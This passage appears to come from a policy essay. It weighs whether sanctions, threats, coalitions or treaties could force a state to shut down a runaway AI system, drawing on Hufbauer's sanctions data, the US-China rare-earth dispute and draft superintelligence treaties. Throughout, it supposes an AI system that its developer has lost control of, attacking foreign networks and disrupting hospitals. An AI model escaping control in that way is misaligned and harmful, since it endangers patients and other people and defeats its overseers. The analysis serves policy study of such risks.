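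Time is a bigger problem. In the 2007 data, successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.5 years. The book rounds every episode to whole years, with a minimum of one, so a government that yields in nine days and one that holds out for eleven months both count as one year. The average still suggests that a state facing a fast-spreading system should not count on sanctions to stop it in time.

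Threats may work faster than sanctions. Hufbauer credits threats alone with persuading South Korea and Taiwan to stop pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and with reversing a coup in Paraguay in 1996. A government that expects to give way in the end has good reason to do so before sanctions start. The governments that end up under sanctions therefore tend to be the more stubborn ones, which makes sanctions look less useful than they are.

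For a threat to work, H has to believe that A will carry it out and will stop if H complies. H will know that A's ban on chip sales would cost A's own chipmakers $2.5 billion a year, so A could make the threat more credible by compensating them in advance. Besides releasing the delayed chips, A could offer to send engineers to help with the shutdown.

A coalition helps less reliably than governments assume. Hufbauer and colleagues found that when the goal was major, successful cases involved more international cooperation than failed ones, but for modest goals there was little difference. Partners can cut off substitute supplies, but they also have to agree on the measures, and they tend to settle for weaker ones. To restrict chips, A probably needs the cooperation of only the few countries that could replace its supplies.

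### When the host is the United States or China

Nearly all of this evidence concerns large states pressing small ones. In the median case, the sanctioning state's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's. According to the book, sanctions against a larger target with more leverage can be expected to fail unless the sanctioning state cares much more about the issue, and are unlikely to succeed even then.

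An injured state might well care more than the host state about shutting down a dangerous system. If an American company's system were disrupting hospitals in a country of ten million people, shutting it down would be that government's most urgent task and perhaps a minor matter in Washington. But the injured state would probably buy its AI chips from American companies and keep its government records on American cloud servers, so it could not cut off the United States without hurting itself first.

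The United States has tools that smaller states lack. In a reply to Hufbauer, the political scientist Eric Lorber describes how the US Treasury made European and Asian companies choose between doing business in American financial markets and doing business in Iran. Many left Iran. If a small state made companies choose between its own market and the United States, few would give up the American market.

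Even the United States does not always succeed when it applies economic pressure alone. According to Hufbauer, it succeeded in 10 of 19 such episodes before 1970 and in 11 of 54 from 1970 to 2014.

Australia's response to the 2026 intrusion into its Medicare portal fit this imbalance. Australia had no basis for countermeasures without a clear American breach. It could still have used retorsion, but every step it announced, from the complaint to OpenAI's chief executive to the planned regulator, targeted companies.

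Australia had little to threaten Washington with. It relies on the United States for defence, has arranged to buy American nuclear-powered submarines, and has hired Amazon to build the cloud system for its most secret intelligence data. But the intrusion was also minor, so this one case can't show whether Australia would have been as restrained if hospitals had gone offline.

A small state may do better to press the company than the host state. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. Italy's demands were easy to meet, and OpenAI wanted Italian users. A company that has lost control of its system may find it harder to comply, but it would still want to keep its customers abroad.

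Some smaller states also control technology that the United States and China need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments could enforce limits on AI through the handful of companies that make specialised hardware.

Taiwan and the Netherlands could slow the American AI industry more than Australia could, but they would risk a great deal by trying. Taiwan depends on American military support, and the machines made by the Dutch company ASML contain American parts. Both countries could act more safely as part of a large group that included the EU and Japan.

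### China's rare-earth licences

A host state can also retaliate. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China responded by requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets containing them. These magnets are used in cars, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths.

The effect was quick. China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May were about 74% lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago car plant for a week because it was short of magnets. Meanwhile, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%. On 12 May each side cut its rates by 115 percentage points for 90 days. Magnet shipments recovered only after further talks in London in June.

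The two countries repeated the cycle in the autumn. In September the United States issued its ownership rule for subsidiaries of restricted companies. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its list and claimed control over some foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a one-year settlement when they met in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its October rules, and the United States suspended its ownership rule and halved a 20% tariff that it had linked to fentanyl. China kept its April licensing system but agreed to issue licences more freely. Each government suspended its newest measures in return for the other doing the same, but neither abandoned the policy behind them.

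Suppose H refines a metal that A's chipmakers need, and answers A's chip ban by withholding it. A's chipmakers would lose their sales to H and then their supply of the metal. A shortage of one cheap input can stop an expensive production line, so H could lose less in metal sales than A loses in chip production. Hufbauer warns that sanctions lose support at home when their costs fall heavily on particular groups, so A's chipmakers might soon lobby to end the ban while the AI system was still running.

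A can reduce this risk by finding out which of H's exports it cannot replace and stockpiling them before it acts. China's case also suggests keeping the demand simple. The American and Chinese leaders could trade one restriction for another because both wanted commerce to resume, but A does not want a deal in which H lifts its mineral ban and A lifts its chip ban while the runaway system stays on.

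### What proposals for AI treaties assume

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), the fullest draft treaty on this subject, relies on economic pressure mainly against states that do not join. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers such systems likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds them soon.

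Treaty members would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²² and put every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, under supervision. They would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council found a violation, it could call for sanctions.

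The draft also allows sabotage and military strikes against a state that is close to building superintelligence. Outside emergencies, members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

This plan has some advantages over A's position. Few countries could easily replace both American and Chinese trade, so the coalition could impose costs well above those in most past cases. Its export controls also slow an outsider without having to change anyone's mind, because they leave it short of chips, although they do little about chips it already has. Members would still owe outsiders their existing trade obligations.

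The strongest objection is that the treaty's collective sanctions would be weakest against the United States and China, which host most frontier AI development. Those two countries would be the Executive Council's only initial members, and the draft requires consensus for any proactive decision, so each could apparently block a call for sanctions against itself.

Scher and colleagues could answer that each country would watch the other and could impose its own sanctions without the Council. That is true, but the rare-earth dispute suggests that each would hit the other's supply chains until they agreed on a truce, and such a truce would not guarantee that the training run had stopped.

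The plan also needs a success rate that sanctions have never had. The draft compares the danger of one superintelligence built by a single outsider to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, so enforcement has to work every time. If five outsiders were trying to build one and each had an independent 34% chance of giving way, the chance that all five would give way would be less than 1 in 200. Even at 90% each, it would be only 59%. The draft's own commentary notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft therefore keeps force in reserve, and its case would be much weaker without it.

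Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states would need little enforcement. They assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They reason that a race would therefore invite a preemptive attack by a rival, and that even the winner might lose control of the system or lose its own democracy to it. They conclude that each state would be better off if nobody raced.

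They call this a trust dilemma. In their example, two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because it would get 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing.

With their numbers, a state needs little trust in its rival to prefer holding back. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, about 11%. On this view, imperfect monitoring would be enough, and fear of the conflict that a race would cause might take the place of sanctions.

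The result depends on payoffs that assume governments are rational and well informed about superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that they assume this and do not argue for it. If a government believes it could win the race safely, and values racing alone at 12 instead of 2, it will race whatever its rival does, since 12 is better than 10 if the rival holds back and 1 is better than 0 if it races.

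Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing to build a dangerous AI system makes sense. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own system. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build such a system, which it considers just as bad. Katzke and Futerman argue that both countries would still prefer an agreement under which neither builds one. That holds for governments that mainly want to survive, but less clearly for one that wants to dominate.

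The model fits H's government poorly. The government has seen the evidence about its runaway system and left the system running, so it either doubts the danger or expects the harm to fall on others. If it doubts the danger, A might achieve more by letting H's engineers examine the attacks on A's networks than by raising tariffs again. If it expects the harm to fall on others, A has to make the refusal expensive for H, which is possible only if H depends on A economically.
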